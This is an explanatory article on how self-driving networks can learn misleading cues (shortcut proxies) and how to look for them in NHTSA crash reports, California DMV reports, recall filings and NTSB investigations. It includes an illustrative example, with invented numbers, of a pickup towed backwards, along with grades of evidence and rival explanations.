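# Learned proxies in self-driving systems: how to look for them in crash, disengagement and investigation records

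## What a learned proxy is and where one could arise in a driving system

A learned proxy is a cue that a trained system relies on instead of the thing that matters, because the two coincided in its training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of image classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but miss a cow on a beach, because grass was a good enough sign of a cow in most of the training pictures. The paper calls such a rule a shortcut. Self-driving cars depend on networks that companies train on recorded driving, so the same fault can arise in them and could cause a collision.

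Outsiders can rarely examine those networks, but in the United States they can read crash reports and recall filings submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), California's reports on when test cars went back to human control, and published accident investigations. To search these records for proxies, they need some knowledge of which parts of a driving system come from training, and a definition of a proxy strict enough to exclude other kinds of failure.

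### The parts of a driving system

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises at all times. At Levels 3 to 5 an automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task within set conditions. At Level 3, however, a person must still respond to the system's requests for help, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*.

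Waymo runs the largest US driverless taxi service, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each of the car's sensors does. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses to supply the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Radar measures speed and works in rain, fog and dust.

In the classic design, as described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), the software then works in a fixed order. Perception finds the objects and the drivable road in the sensor data. Prediction forecasts how each object will move over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Between perception and prediction there is usually a tracker, which links detections over time so that the system recognizes a pickup truck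 as the same object from frame to frame. In the system that Cui, Nguyen and colleagues built at Uber's self-driving unit, the tracker produced a position, speed, heading and bounding box for each vehicle ten times a second (*Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, 2019). Heading here means the direction the vehicle's nose points, which is usually also the direction it travels.

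Many systems also use a high-definition map of lanes, signs and signals. Waymo uses its map as an input alongside its sensors, which frees the onboard computer to process anything new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. An error in the map can cause a driving error even when no trained component is at fault.

A wrong answer from a person can do the same. Driverless fleets have staff who provide remote assistance, meaning information or advice to a vehicle that still drives itself. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual road closure as a typical reason for one of Aurora's driverless trucks to ask for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, and that the car can reject their suggestions. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, doubts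 that this safeguard is dependable, citing a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. The senator's staff questioned seven companies, and none would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Of the seven, only Tesla lets remote staff drive a car themselves, at up to 10 miles per hour.

### Which parts engineers train and which they write

Perception is almost always trained. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) already described deep-learning perception as an industry-standard component in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Trackers are more often hand-written. Cui and colleagues, for example, used a Kalman filter, a formula that corrects a running estimate with each new noisy measurement.

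Engineers wrote older predictors by hand, assuming that a driver would hold the steering and acceleration steady or follow a lane on the map. Newer predictors are learned neural networks. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Waymo's research that takes in five seconds of history and forecasts the next eleven. It receives each road user's position, heading, velocity and box size, along with road lines and traffic light states, but no images.

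Planning was the last part of the driving system to rely mainly on hand-written rules, and it now usually combines them with learned behavior. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes how Motional began to replace its rule-based planner with a trained one. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, says that Aurora writes the firm rules of the road in by hand, such as stopping at a red light, and lets the system learn the rest from expert drivers.

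An end-to-end system trains the whole chain together. In a pure version, one network takes in sensor data and puts out a path or steering commands, with no list of objects in between that an engineer could check. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasts the company's end-to-end network with rivals' separate modules in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Other companies train end to end but keep some structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that still produces explicit objects and road layouts, plus a separate layer that checks each proposed path. That layer is itself partly AI, so it could in principle have proxies of its own. Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, presents a similar compromise at General Motors and argues that adding safety limits to a pure end-to-end network makes it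 safer but not much easier to inspect. All of these companies are advertising their own designs, which makes their remarks about rivals somewhat less reliable. Urmson predicts that no system sold as end-to-end will be one in practice, because its makers will have to patch it with rules.

A driving system's design affects which proxies it can learn. Hu criticizes modular systems because each part passes on only what engineers chose to pass on. A predictor that receives only boxes and velocities can't pick up an irrelevant pattern in the pavement or make use of a tow hook, because it receives neither. An end-to-end network has access to both, and training determines which of them it uses. Waymo says of its own large models that this approach "lets the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". That is an advantage, but it also allows the network to learn a proxy.

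### The definition as a test

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It used location. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

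No amount of testing on the original arrangement could have exposed this, since all three rules give the same answers there. The cue and the target have to come apart. Write f for the system's output, c for the state of the cue C, and t for the state of the target T, with the rest of the scene fixed. The system relies on C in place of T if

- f(c′, t) ≠ f(c, t): the output changes when the cue changes and the target stays the same; and
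- f(c, t′) = f(c, t): the output stays the same when the target changes and the cue does not.

Both conditions are necessary. A forecast that depends on heading can be sensible, because a parked car's heading is a good guide to where it will pull out. And a forecast that does not depend on the target may come from a network that has learned nothing useful about the object. Real networks will often give some weight to both heading and the target, and then it is useful to compare the sizes of the two changes.

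### A worked example: the truck towed backwards

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company trains a predictor on one million observations of moving vehicles. In 999,000 of them, or 99.9%, the vehicle travels in the direction it faces. The other 1,000 are 950 cars in reverse and 50 vehicles being towed backwards. Suppose also that slight noise in measured motion at low speed gives the wrong direction for 3,000 slow vehicles, none of them under tow. This noise is a fair assumption, since Cui and colleagues point out that small errors in position produce large errors in any direction computed from them.

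| Rule the predictor could learn | Correct out of 1,000,000 | Correct out of the 50 under tow |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles go where the nose points | 999,000 | 0 |
| The same, but backwards if the reversing lights are on | 999,950 | 0 |
| Vehicles keep going the way they were moving | 997,000 | 50 |

The only rule that handles the tow has the worst score. Training lowers the average error, so it pushes the network towards relying on the nose, and then on the reversing lights. The rise from 99.9% to 99.995% would look like excellent progress on a chart of results, but it would not correct the errors on the fifty trucks. A fresh test set of 100,000 observations from the same roads would contain about five such trucks.

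Suppose a tow truck crosses the car's lane from left to right, pulling a pickup by its rear end, so the pickup's nose points left. The pickup's centre is 6 metres left of the middle of the lane and moving right at 5 metres per second. A predictor that uses the nose to determine the direction of travel will place the pickup 16 metres to the left after two seconds. It will actually be 4 metres to the right, having crossed the middle of the lane at 1.2 seconds. In the forecast, the tow truck moves right and the pickup moves left, so a gap opens between them where the car is heading. Each new forecast repeats the error, because it starts from the pickup's correct position but sends it left again. The example has some basis in real events, since Waymo cars have hit a truck under tow.

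In the test, C is the pickup's heading and T is its direction of travel. The forecast reverses if the pickup is turned around on the tow truck's hook, even though its motion is unchanged. If the tow truck reverses course while the pickup keeps facing the same way, the forecast stays the same.

More data might fix this. Baniodeh and colleagues trained on 541 million examples. At the invented rate of fifty per million, about 27,000 of them would show a backwards tow, which might well be enough for a large network to learn the exception. Their model also receives velocity separately from heading, so it has the information it needs to get this case right. Geirhos and colleagues are less hopeful about scale in general. They argue that even very large datasets keep their systematic biases, and backwards tows would still be a small share of a larger collection of ordinary traffic.

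### Spurious, context-bound and designed proxies

Spurious cues are proxies with no causal link to the thing that matters. Geirhos and colleagues cite a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and using the hospital's pneumonia rate. In driving, the cue might be a scratch on the lens of the one test car that filmed most of a company's fire engines, since a scratch on any other car's lens would not make a fire engine more likely.

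A vehicle's heading, by contrast, is informative about its motion, because wheels roll forwards far more easily than they slide, and it misleads only in unusual situations. It is a context-bound cue, one that is sound in some places or situations and misleading in others. The self-driving car's own current speed is another. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that laboratory driving models can score competitively using only the car's own motion and its navigation route. Context-bound cues are probably the harder kind to deal with, because a developer can't remove them without making the system worse. For example, a predictor without access to heading would do worse on nearly every vehicle.

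Causal and spurious cues both correlate with the target in the training data, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge of how the world works. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) does this formally, using physics and geometry.

Engineers also create stand-ins deliberately, and those are designed proxies. Cui and colleagues supply a clear one. When their network predicted positions freely, 26% of its forecasts were physically impossible for a car, with turns that were too tight, for example. So they added a hand-written final layer that moves each vehicle like a two-axle car whose wheels don't slip. The layer fixes the angle β between the direction of motion and the heading:

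β = arctan( l_r / (l_f + l_r) × tan γ )

Here γ is the steering angle, which the engineers capped at 45 degrees, and l_f and l_r are the distances from the vehicle's centre to its front and rear wheels. If the centre is midway between the axles, β can't exceed about 27 degrees. The towed pickup is moving at 180 degrees to its nose. Unless the tracker supplies a negative speed, in effect labelling the pickup as reversing, this layer can't represent the pickup's motion, however well the preceding network was trained.

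To a bystander, a crash caused by that layer would look identical to one caused by a network that had learned to follow the nose. The mistakes have different origins and so need different repairs. An engineer can find and rewrite the formula, but there is no single line of code to correct for a learned behaviour.

### Ignorance and sensing limits

Many failures involve no proxy. For example, a detector may fail to report an overturned trailer because its training data contained none. This failure satisfies the second half of the test, since the output doesn't respond to the target, but there is no particular cue that the output follows instead. It can be hard to tell from a single event whether a failure came from a proxy or from missing training data. If a car hits an overturned trailer, the network may have had no training examples of trailers on their side, or it may have relied on visible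 wheels at road level to detect vehicles. Deciding between these explanations would require more cases involving trailers, some with visible wheels and some without.

In a sensing limit, the information never reaches the software in usable form. Norden and colleagues tested openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system from Comma AI, in roughly 40,000 miles of simulated highway driving. In some of the crashes, low sun blinded the camera and the car ran into the vehicle ahead. In the case they examined, the perception system reasonably reported high uncertainty about where the lead car was. The hand-written planner handled that uncertainty badly, acting on an average position that had shifted well forward, and accelerated. The simulator had no radar, which most cars running openpilot have, and the researchers acknowledge that radar might have prevented some of these crashes. An extra sensor would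 help much less with the towed pickup, because the predictor already receives the pickup's motion but does not use it.

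## Which public records exist and what each contains

Most public records on automated driving are companies' reports on their own cars. A regulator decides which events require a report and which questions are on the form. Both decisions limit a search for learned proxies, because an error that triggers no report is missing from the records, and a report without a scene description can't show which cues were present.

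### Federal crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. NHTSA served it on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order now names 106 companies. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects them to report about 5,425 ADS crashes and 3,704 Level 2 crashes a year.

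A crash falls under the order if the system was in use at any moment from 30 seconds before the impact to the end of the crash. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because the software had handed control to the driver a second before impact. The order also counts a car as involved if it touched nothing but its steering or braking contributed to a collision between others. For example, a robotaxi might stop for a shadow and cause the second car behind it to run into the first.

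The deadline depends on severity. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle struck a "vulnerable road user" (a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists). For an ADS, the five-day rule also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Reports of less serious ADS crashes with property damage are due by the 15th of the following month, but only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the ADS car struck the other vehicle. Less serious Level 2 crashes don't have to be reported.

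These thresholds date from an amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares them with the earlier version, which gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required them to report every ADS crash, however slight. Companies also had to file a monthly report even when nothing had happened, and two companies sometimes had to report the same crash. The amendment mostly cut paperwork, but it also removed some evidence. Companies no longer have to report a crash in which another driver bumps an ADS car and does less than $1,000 of damage, with no injury or other serious consequence.

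NHTSA wanted to filter out incidents in which a stationary car was hit through no fault of its own, but the filter also removes some cases where the car stopped for no good reason. Unnecessary braking is one of the likelier results of a misleading cue, and its usual consequence is a minor rear-end collision. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to California from 2018 to 2022, according to a journal study cited in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A count of minor rear-end crashes before and after June 2025 may therefore show a drop unrelated to better software. NHTSA accepts that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still, but says it still receives the severe cases and that "fender benders" have rarely helped its investigations. It also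 declined to collect near misses because of the extra work for companies.

The agency posts the reports as spreadsheets every month. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists the main contents:

- the reporting company, and the make, model and year of the vehicle
- the month and year of the crash
- the road type and surface conditions
- what the vehicle collided with
- whether the police investigated
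- a narrative of the events before, during and after the crash

NHTSA adds its own identifiers, including the Same Incident ID, which links separate reports of a single crash. A researcher who ignores it will count some crashes twice. The agency withholds the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number to protect personal data. The files have no column for the part of the software that failed. They also omit mileage, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate without figures from elsewhere, and NHTSA says it did not design the program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

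### What companies can redact from a crash report

A company can ask NHTSA to treat three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions its makers built it for), and the narrative.

If a robotaxi hit the pickup towed backwards from the previous section, the company would have to report the crash, and a full narrative would probably mention the tow truck. With the narrative redacted, the entry would describe only a collision between a robotaxi and a pickup, and no outsider could distinguish it from hundreds of ordinary ones. Without the software version, a researcher couldn't tell whether a second such crash came before or after an update, and without the domain field, they couldn't tell whether the company had ever meant its car to handle that road.

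Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects mainly to the loss of narratives. It accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should almost never be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information, even to state governments. It says the order already limits what companies can claim, and that the agency will keep reviewing whether it can release more. The reply is correct about the law but doesn't settle the main question of whether a description of a public collision is a trade secret. NHTSA's chief counsel decides that, and a properly filed confidentiality claim keeps the text out of the public file until then.

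Consumer Reports also criticizes the rule that a company must report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, because some companies do not collect the data that would give them notice. It cites a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when NTSB investigators called. NHTSA has kept its definition of notice, pointing out that notice can come from any source, including news reports and lawsuits. That definition widens the duty to report but does not require companies to look for crashes.

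The number of Level 2 crash reports from a manufacturer depends partly on how much data its cars transmit to it. NHTSA warns that a company with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. Operators of ADS fleets miss fewer crashes because they generally monitor every vehicle.

NHTSA expects companies to update only about 9% of Level 2 reports and 4% of the five-day ADS reports, so a company's first account of a crash is usually the only one. The agency doesn't require an independent check of the reports because, it says, checking would delay them, but it does compare them with police reports, complaints and press coverage. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency expects its analysts to review three quarters of the reports in only 15 minutes each. The analysts use the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, and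 a short, incomplete report can be enough for that.

The order's long-term status is not settled. NHTSA needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect this information, and the office granted it for three years on March 6, 2023. On May 26, 2026, NHTSA published its request for another three years on the existing terms. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation, and Sidley notes that the proposed rule may expand what companies have to report.

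### California's disengagement reports

Crash reports omit every error that a test driver caught in time to prevent a crash. For about a decade, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected records of some of those errors by requiring companies with testing permits to file an annual report of every disengagement. According to the California State Assembly, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had detected its own failure, or because safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For a car without a driver, it meant switching off the technology for the safety of the occupants or the public.

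Each entry gives the date, the vehicle, the type of road, who or what initiated the disengagement, and the company's own description of the cause. The description is the useful part for a search. If a test driver braked before the car reached the towed pickup, the company might write that the system had predicted another vehicle's path incorrectly. That would identify prediction as the function that failed, which a crash report seldom does. But if the description didn't mention the tow truck, readers would have no reason to suspect the pickup's heading.

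California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) covers the most recent full year, from December 1, 2024 to November 30, 2025. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles on the state's public roads in that period. About 4.2 million of those miles had no driver in the car, according to the Assembly's figures.

These reports cover only driving under testing permits. A company with a deployment permit, which allows it to carry the paying public, did not have to report disengagements from that service. The reports also exclude simulation, private roads, driving in other states and Level 2 systems. The exemption for deployed cars is the most serious gap because it left most of the largest fleet's driving out of the record. That fleet, Waymo's, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and was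 the most likely to meet rare situations such as a backwards tow.

The DMV also warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. A company that tells its drivers to take over early, or that tests on harder streets, will report more disengagements even if its software is no worse.

### California's replacement for disengagement reports

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of new rules on April 28, 2026. The rules replace disengagement reporting with four reports that are more specific. The details for test vehicles are in California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

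| Report | What triggers it | Test fleets | Deployed fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failure | A person in the driver's seat takes over because of a malfunction | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, mainly for Level 3 cars |
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it | Monthly | Quarterly, mainly for Levels 4 and 5 |
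| Hard braking | The system brakes beyond a set threshold | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles traveled | Any driving in autonomous mode on public roads | Monthly | Quarterly |

All four duties begin for test fleets 120 days after the rules take effect, which is August 26, 2026 if the count starts on the day of approval. The California DMV requires the quarterly reports from deployed fleets starting with the first full calendar quarter after the effective date, which is July to September 2026 on the same assumption.

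For each **system failure**, a company must give the time, the coordinates and a plain-language description of the cause. It chooses the cause from categories such as software, hardware, weather, construction and the actions of other road users. It must report a failure even if its simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened.

However, the new trigger for reporting is narrower than the old one. A disengagement included any takeover that safety required, while a system failure is a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, including cases in which its performance is "degraded or inhibited". A network that relies on a proxy can be confidently wrong about the pickup even when all the software and hardware work as built. Some companies may count the driver's intervention as a response to degraded performance, and others may decide that nothing malfunctioned. If many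 decide that nothing malfunctioned, the new reports will contain fewer proxy errors than the old ones did.

**Immobilizations.** This form records how long the car was stuck, how people tried to move it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. It has a box for several cars from one company stopping within 50 metres of each other, but no box for the cause. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. A similar event would appear on this form as a cluster of stuck cars, and a researcher would need another source to learn that the signals had failed.

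A **hard-braking** event is reportable if it cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. Only roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more count, which excludes most residential streets. Gentler braking isn't reportable even when it is a serious mistake, such as stopping from 40 miles per hour at a steady 4 metres per second squared for an obstacle that isn't there.

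Still, this is probably the most promising of the new records for finding proxies, because it is the only routine report in which the company must state what type of object the system perceived as the reason to brake. The options include another vehicle, a vulnerable road user, an object on the road, a roadside object, and no recognized object. The company must also give the object's distance and closing speed.

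The form has no matching field for what was actually there. If a car brakes for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus, the entry will read "vulnerable road user", as it would for a real pedestrian. Many entries will describe appropriate emergency stops. The coordinates help a little because their four decimal places locate the event to within roughly ten metres. Repeated braking for pedestrians at one spot on an empty highway would be a reason to inspect the site. Deployed fleets are exempt from continuous reporting here too, although California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant for a deployment permit to submit its braking events from the previous 12 months.

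Companies must report how many miles each vehicle drives autonomously. The federal crash files don't include this mileage, which makes it possible to calculate crash rates, at least within California. Makers of privately owned vehicles can instead report total miles without identifying each car, and can leave the time and place out of their failure and immobilization reports.

The rules now also require every company with a testing or deployment permit to send the DMV the full federal crash report, and to keep doing so even if NHTSA withdraws its order. The DMV can demand more, including video from before the crash with the system's tracking marks drawn over it. For the towed pickup, such video could show whether the tracker got the truck's motion right. Companies also supply a redacted copy of the data they submit, with a justification for each redaction. This redacted copy is the one that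 may be open to requests under the state's public records law, so the public may never see the video.

Since July 1, 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a car in autonomous mode appears to break a traffic law. The notice records the alleged violation, time, place and license plate, but nothing about the software. Unlike most of these records, it comes from outside the company.

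### Investigations, recalls and long reports

Routine reports are mainly useful for finding events that deserve a closer look. A smaller number of records go deeper into the cause.

NHTSA opens a defect investigation when crash reports, owners' complaints or news stories suggest a pattern, and it can open a recall query if it doubts that an earlier recall fixed the problem. The public file normally contains a summary of the reasons for opening the investigation, the agency's letters to the company, any answers that are not confidential, and a closing summary. During an investigation, the agency can demand information that the crash form leaves out, such as mileage. Its letters are useful even when the answers are confidential, because they often list the incidents that its engineers regard as similar. The engineers judge similarity by outward behavior, which can have different causes. For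 example, NHTSA investigated complaints of inappropriate hard braking by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Hard stops like these could come from a learned proxy, a faulty sensor or a cautious hand-written rule.

A manufacturer must file a Part 573 report with NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. The report covers the number of affected vehicles, the defect, the safety risk, the cause, the events that led to the decision, and the remedy. NHTSA publishes these reports on its website. They are short, and the company's lawyers have usually reviewed them closely, but the description of the cause sometimes identifies the function that failed in a sentence or two.

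Pony.ai's recall followed an October 2021 crash in which one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the explanation quoted by the California State Assembly, a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. This shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Without that explanation, the crash could have looked like a perception failure, perhaps one involving a misleading cue. The diagnostic fault is a clear rival explanation, meaning an account of a failure that does not involve a learned proxy. The crash also shows the value of the 30-second rule, since the system was already off when the car hit the sign.

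The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates a small number of road crashes in depth. It publishes a report with a probable cause and recommendations, and usually a docket of supporting documents such as interviews and analyses of vehicle data. It can't order a recall. The manufacturer normally takes part in the investigation, giving investigators access to the vehicle's logs and helping to interpret them, so the investigators depend partly on the company's expertise. In the Ford case, this access let them establish that Ford had data programs for evaluating its system but had never designed them to transmit crash data, which no crash report would have contained.

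A company can also commission its own investigation. Cruise hired a law firm and an engineering consultancy after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023. These investigators may see internal messages and software logs that no outsider could obtain. But the company chooses the investigators and usually decides how much to publish, so it helps to check whether the raw data was published with the conclusions.

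### What each record can show

In the table below, the failing function is perception, prediction or planning. "Sometimes" in the last column means a person has described a likely cue, not that anyone has tested for a learned proxy.

| Record | Outward error | Context | Failing function | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash report | Yes, if it led to a reportable crash | Partly, and very little after redaction | Rarely | Rarely, in the narrative |
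| Disengagement report | Often | Road type and a short description | Often, in the company's words | Rarely |
| System-failure report | Yes, if the company counts it as a malfunction | Time, place and a short description | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Immobilization report | Yes | Time, place and duration | No | No |
| Hard-braking report | Only the braking, which may have been correct | Time, place and distance to the object | No | The type of object perceived, without confirmation |
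| Police notice | Yes, as an officer saw it | Time and place | No | No |
| NHTSA investigation file | Yes, often across many events | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes, from a pattern |
| Part 573 report | Yes | In summary | Often | Sometimes, in the company's words |
| NTSB report | Yes, in detail | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, from vehicle data |
| Company-commissioned report | Yes, in detail | Yes | Usually | Sometimes, from internal logs |

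## What counts as evidence that a system relied on the wrong cue

Most of these records describe what a car did, and a learned proxy is only one of several possible reasons for it. Four grades of evidence help to keep a suspicion apart from a finding:

- Grade 1, an outward error only. The car did something wrong, and the record gives no sign of which cue it followed.
- Grade 2, a cluster. Similar errors recur in one context, such as at gates or in low sun.
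- Grade 3, an official account. The company or an investigator identifies the cue, or the conditions under which the system fails.
- Grade 4, a changed cue. Someone changed the cue, kept the rest of the scene the same, and the behavior changed.

The grades measure how firmly the evidence ties an error to a cue, regardless of how serious the crash was. They also don't show whether the part that failed was learned in training, so each case needs a separate entry for that, marked yes, no or unknown.

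### What each grade requires

Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) on a collision in Phoenix is typical of grade 1. A driverless car hit a utility pole on the right side of an alley at 8 miles per hour, in clear weather, during a parking maneuver and within its operational design domain. The report does not describe how the software interpreted the pole.

For grade 2, the incidents need a common context. NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume*, which opened an investigation of Waymo in May 2024, grouped collisions with stationary objects such as gates and chains. A cluster like this suggests a common cause, but that cause could be a map error or a sensing limit as easily as a proxy.

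The direction of an error can help identify the cue a system relied on. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this idea to networks that act on camera images and a written instruction. In training, each task always appears with its own irrelevant visual cue, and the test then swaps the cues. The "shortcut rate" counts only the swapped trials in which the network attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training, so ordinary failures don't inflate it. The truck towed backwards is a naturally occurring swap. A wrong forecast of its motion is evidence of reliance on heading only if it predicts that the truck will move in the direction it faces.

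Laboratory researchers can reach grade 4 because they can edit a scene and run the system again. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with six released driving networks. They took real camera frames with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two altered copies of each, one with the pedestrian erased and one relit to resemble night. A separate detector found the pedestrian in every original, 8.5% of the erased copies and 89.9% of the relit ones, so the edits mostly worked as intended.

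Researchers erased the pedestrian from 246 scenes from Singapore and, separately, changed the lighting. Erasing the pedestrian moved the planned path more than relighting did only 4% to 23% of the time. Many of the recorded cars were standing still, when an unchanged plan is usually correct, so the researchers also fed in speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. This gave 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of the pedestrian's position. The pedestrian's presence produced real avoidance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). These results don't give a collision rate, because the networks planned from recorded frames and never drove. They are direct evidence that the plans depended on lighting and hardly at all on the pedestrian, but they don't identify what the lighting was a proxy for.

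Almost any edit changes a network's output a little, so a grade 4 test also needs a threshold. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects one at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They measured the change in the car's planned speed, Δv, and the average shift in its planned path, ADE, and combined them in a score:

R = max( Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m )

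An object mattered if R exceeded 1. The two divisors represent the network's noise. In 99% of trials, listing the same objects in a different order changed the output by no more than these amounts. Suppose removing a parked van raises the planned speed by 3 metres per second and shifts the path by 0.3 metres. R is then 1.5, so the van mattered. If the speed had risen by only 1 metre per second, the change would have been indistinguishable from noise.

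The same experiment tested a less demanding method: reading the network's attention weights, the numbers that control how much each object's information feeds into the output. The weights identified the relevant objects on straight single-lane roads but were less accurate at intersections and on multi-lane roads. A company's picture of its network's attention is therefore not enough for grade 4.

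Outsiders can't run such tests on a robotaxi's software. The nearest public substitute is a repair, provided that the company changed only one thing.

### What moves a case up or down

The evidence in a case usually gets stronger because a regulator or a company releases more information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) required Waymo to explain the "decision-making" behind each of 31 incidents. Waymo also had to supply video from 30 seconds before each collision, with renderings of the car's planned paths and its forecasts for other road users. If those didn't fully explain the behavior, Waymo had to add other views from perception and planning. Three weeks later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) asked for causal factors, failure mechanisms and failure modes, and for every related test and simulation.

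Answers to these questions could raise a case to grade 3, and a simulation that changes only one cue could raise it to grade 4. But an outside reader can't raise the grade based on an answer that is kept confidential.

A case's grade can also go down. Incidents grouped as a cluster go back to being separate grade 1 errors if they turn out to have different causes, or if they share a context only because the cars do most of their driving there. An official account can no longer be relied on if vehicle logs contradict it. A test does not reach grade 4 if the edit changed the target as well as the cue, for example if relighting a picture also hid the pedestrian.

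General research on driving networks doesn't change the grade of any particular crash. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* describes shortcut learning as an open problem in end-to-end driving. That makes proxies plausible before any crash is examined, but the same research applies equally to cars that crashed for other reasons.

### Rival explanations

Each rival explanation should leave a trace of its own, though an outsider may not have access to the record that contains it.

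| Rival explanation | Trace it would leave |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Exact thresholds; the same behavior whenever the conditions hold; a repair that edits or disables one function |
| Planner priority | Correct detection and forecast in the log, followed by a path that accepts the risk |
| Map error | Failures at one location, while the car handles the same object properly elsewhere |
| Sensor limit or occlusion | Glare, fog, dust or an obstruction; little or no sign of the object in the raw sensor data |
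| Remote-assistance error | A logged question and a wrong answer just before the car acts |
| Human driver | Pedal or steering input that overrides the system, or a system that was off |
| Hardware fault | Error codes, a shutdown, or failures confined to one vehicle |
| Object absent from training | Errors with that object in many settings, with no single cue that reverses the result |

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) shows clear signs of a hand-written rule. A "rolling stop" function let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Tesla listed seven conditions for it, including that the car detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians near the intersection and that every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. A network trained on human drivers might also learn to roll through stop signs, but the behavior probably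 wouldn't have such sharp limits, and Tesla couldn't have removed it by switching off one function.

In a bystander's video, a remote-assistance error can look exactly like a perception failure. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a Waymo car in Austin, Texas. The car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, then asked a remote agent whether the bus had active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past. The agent's answer explains this incident, but it may not explain the other passes that the school district reported.

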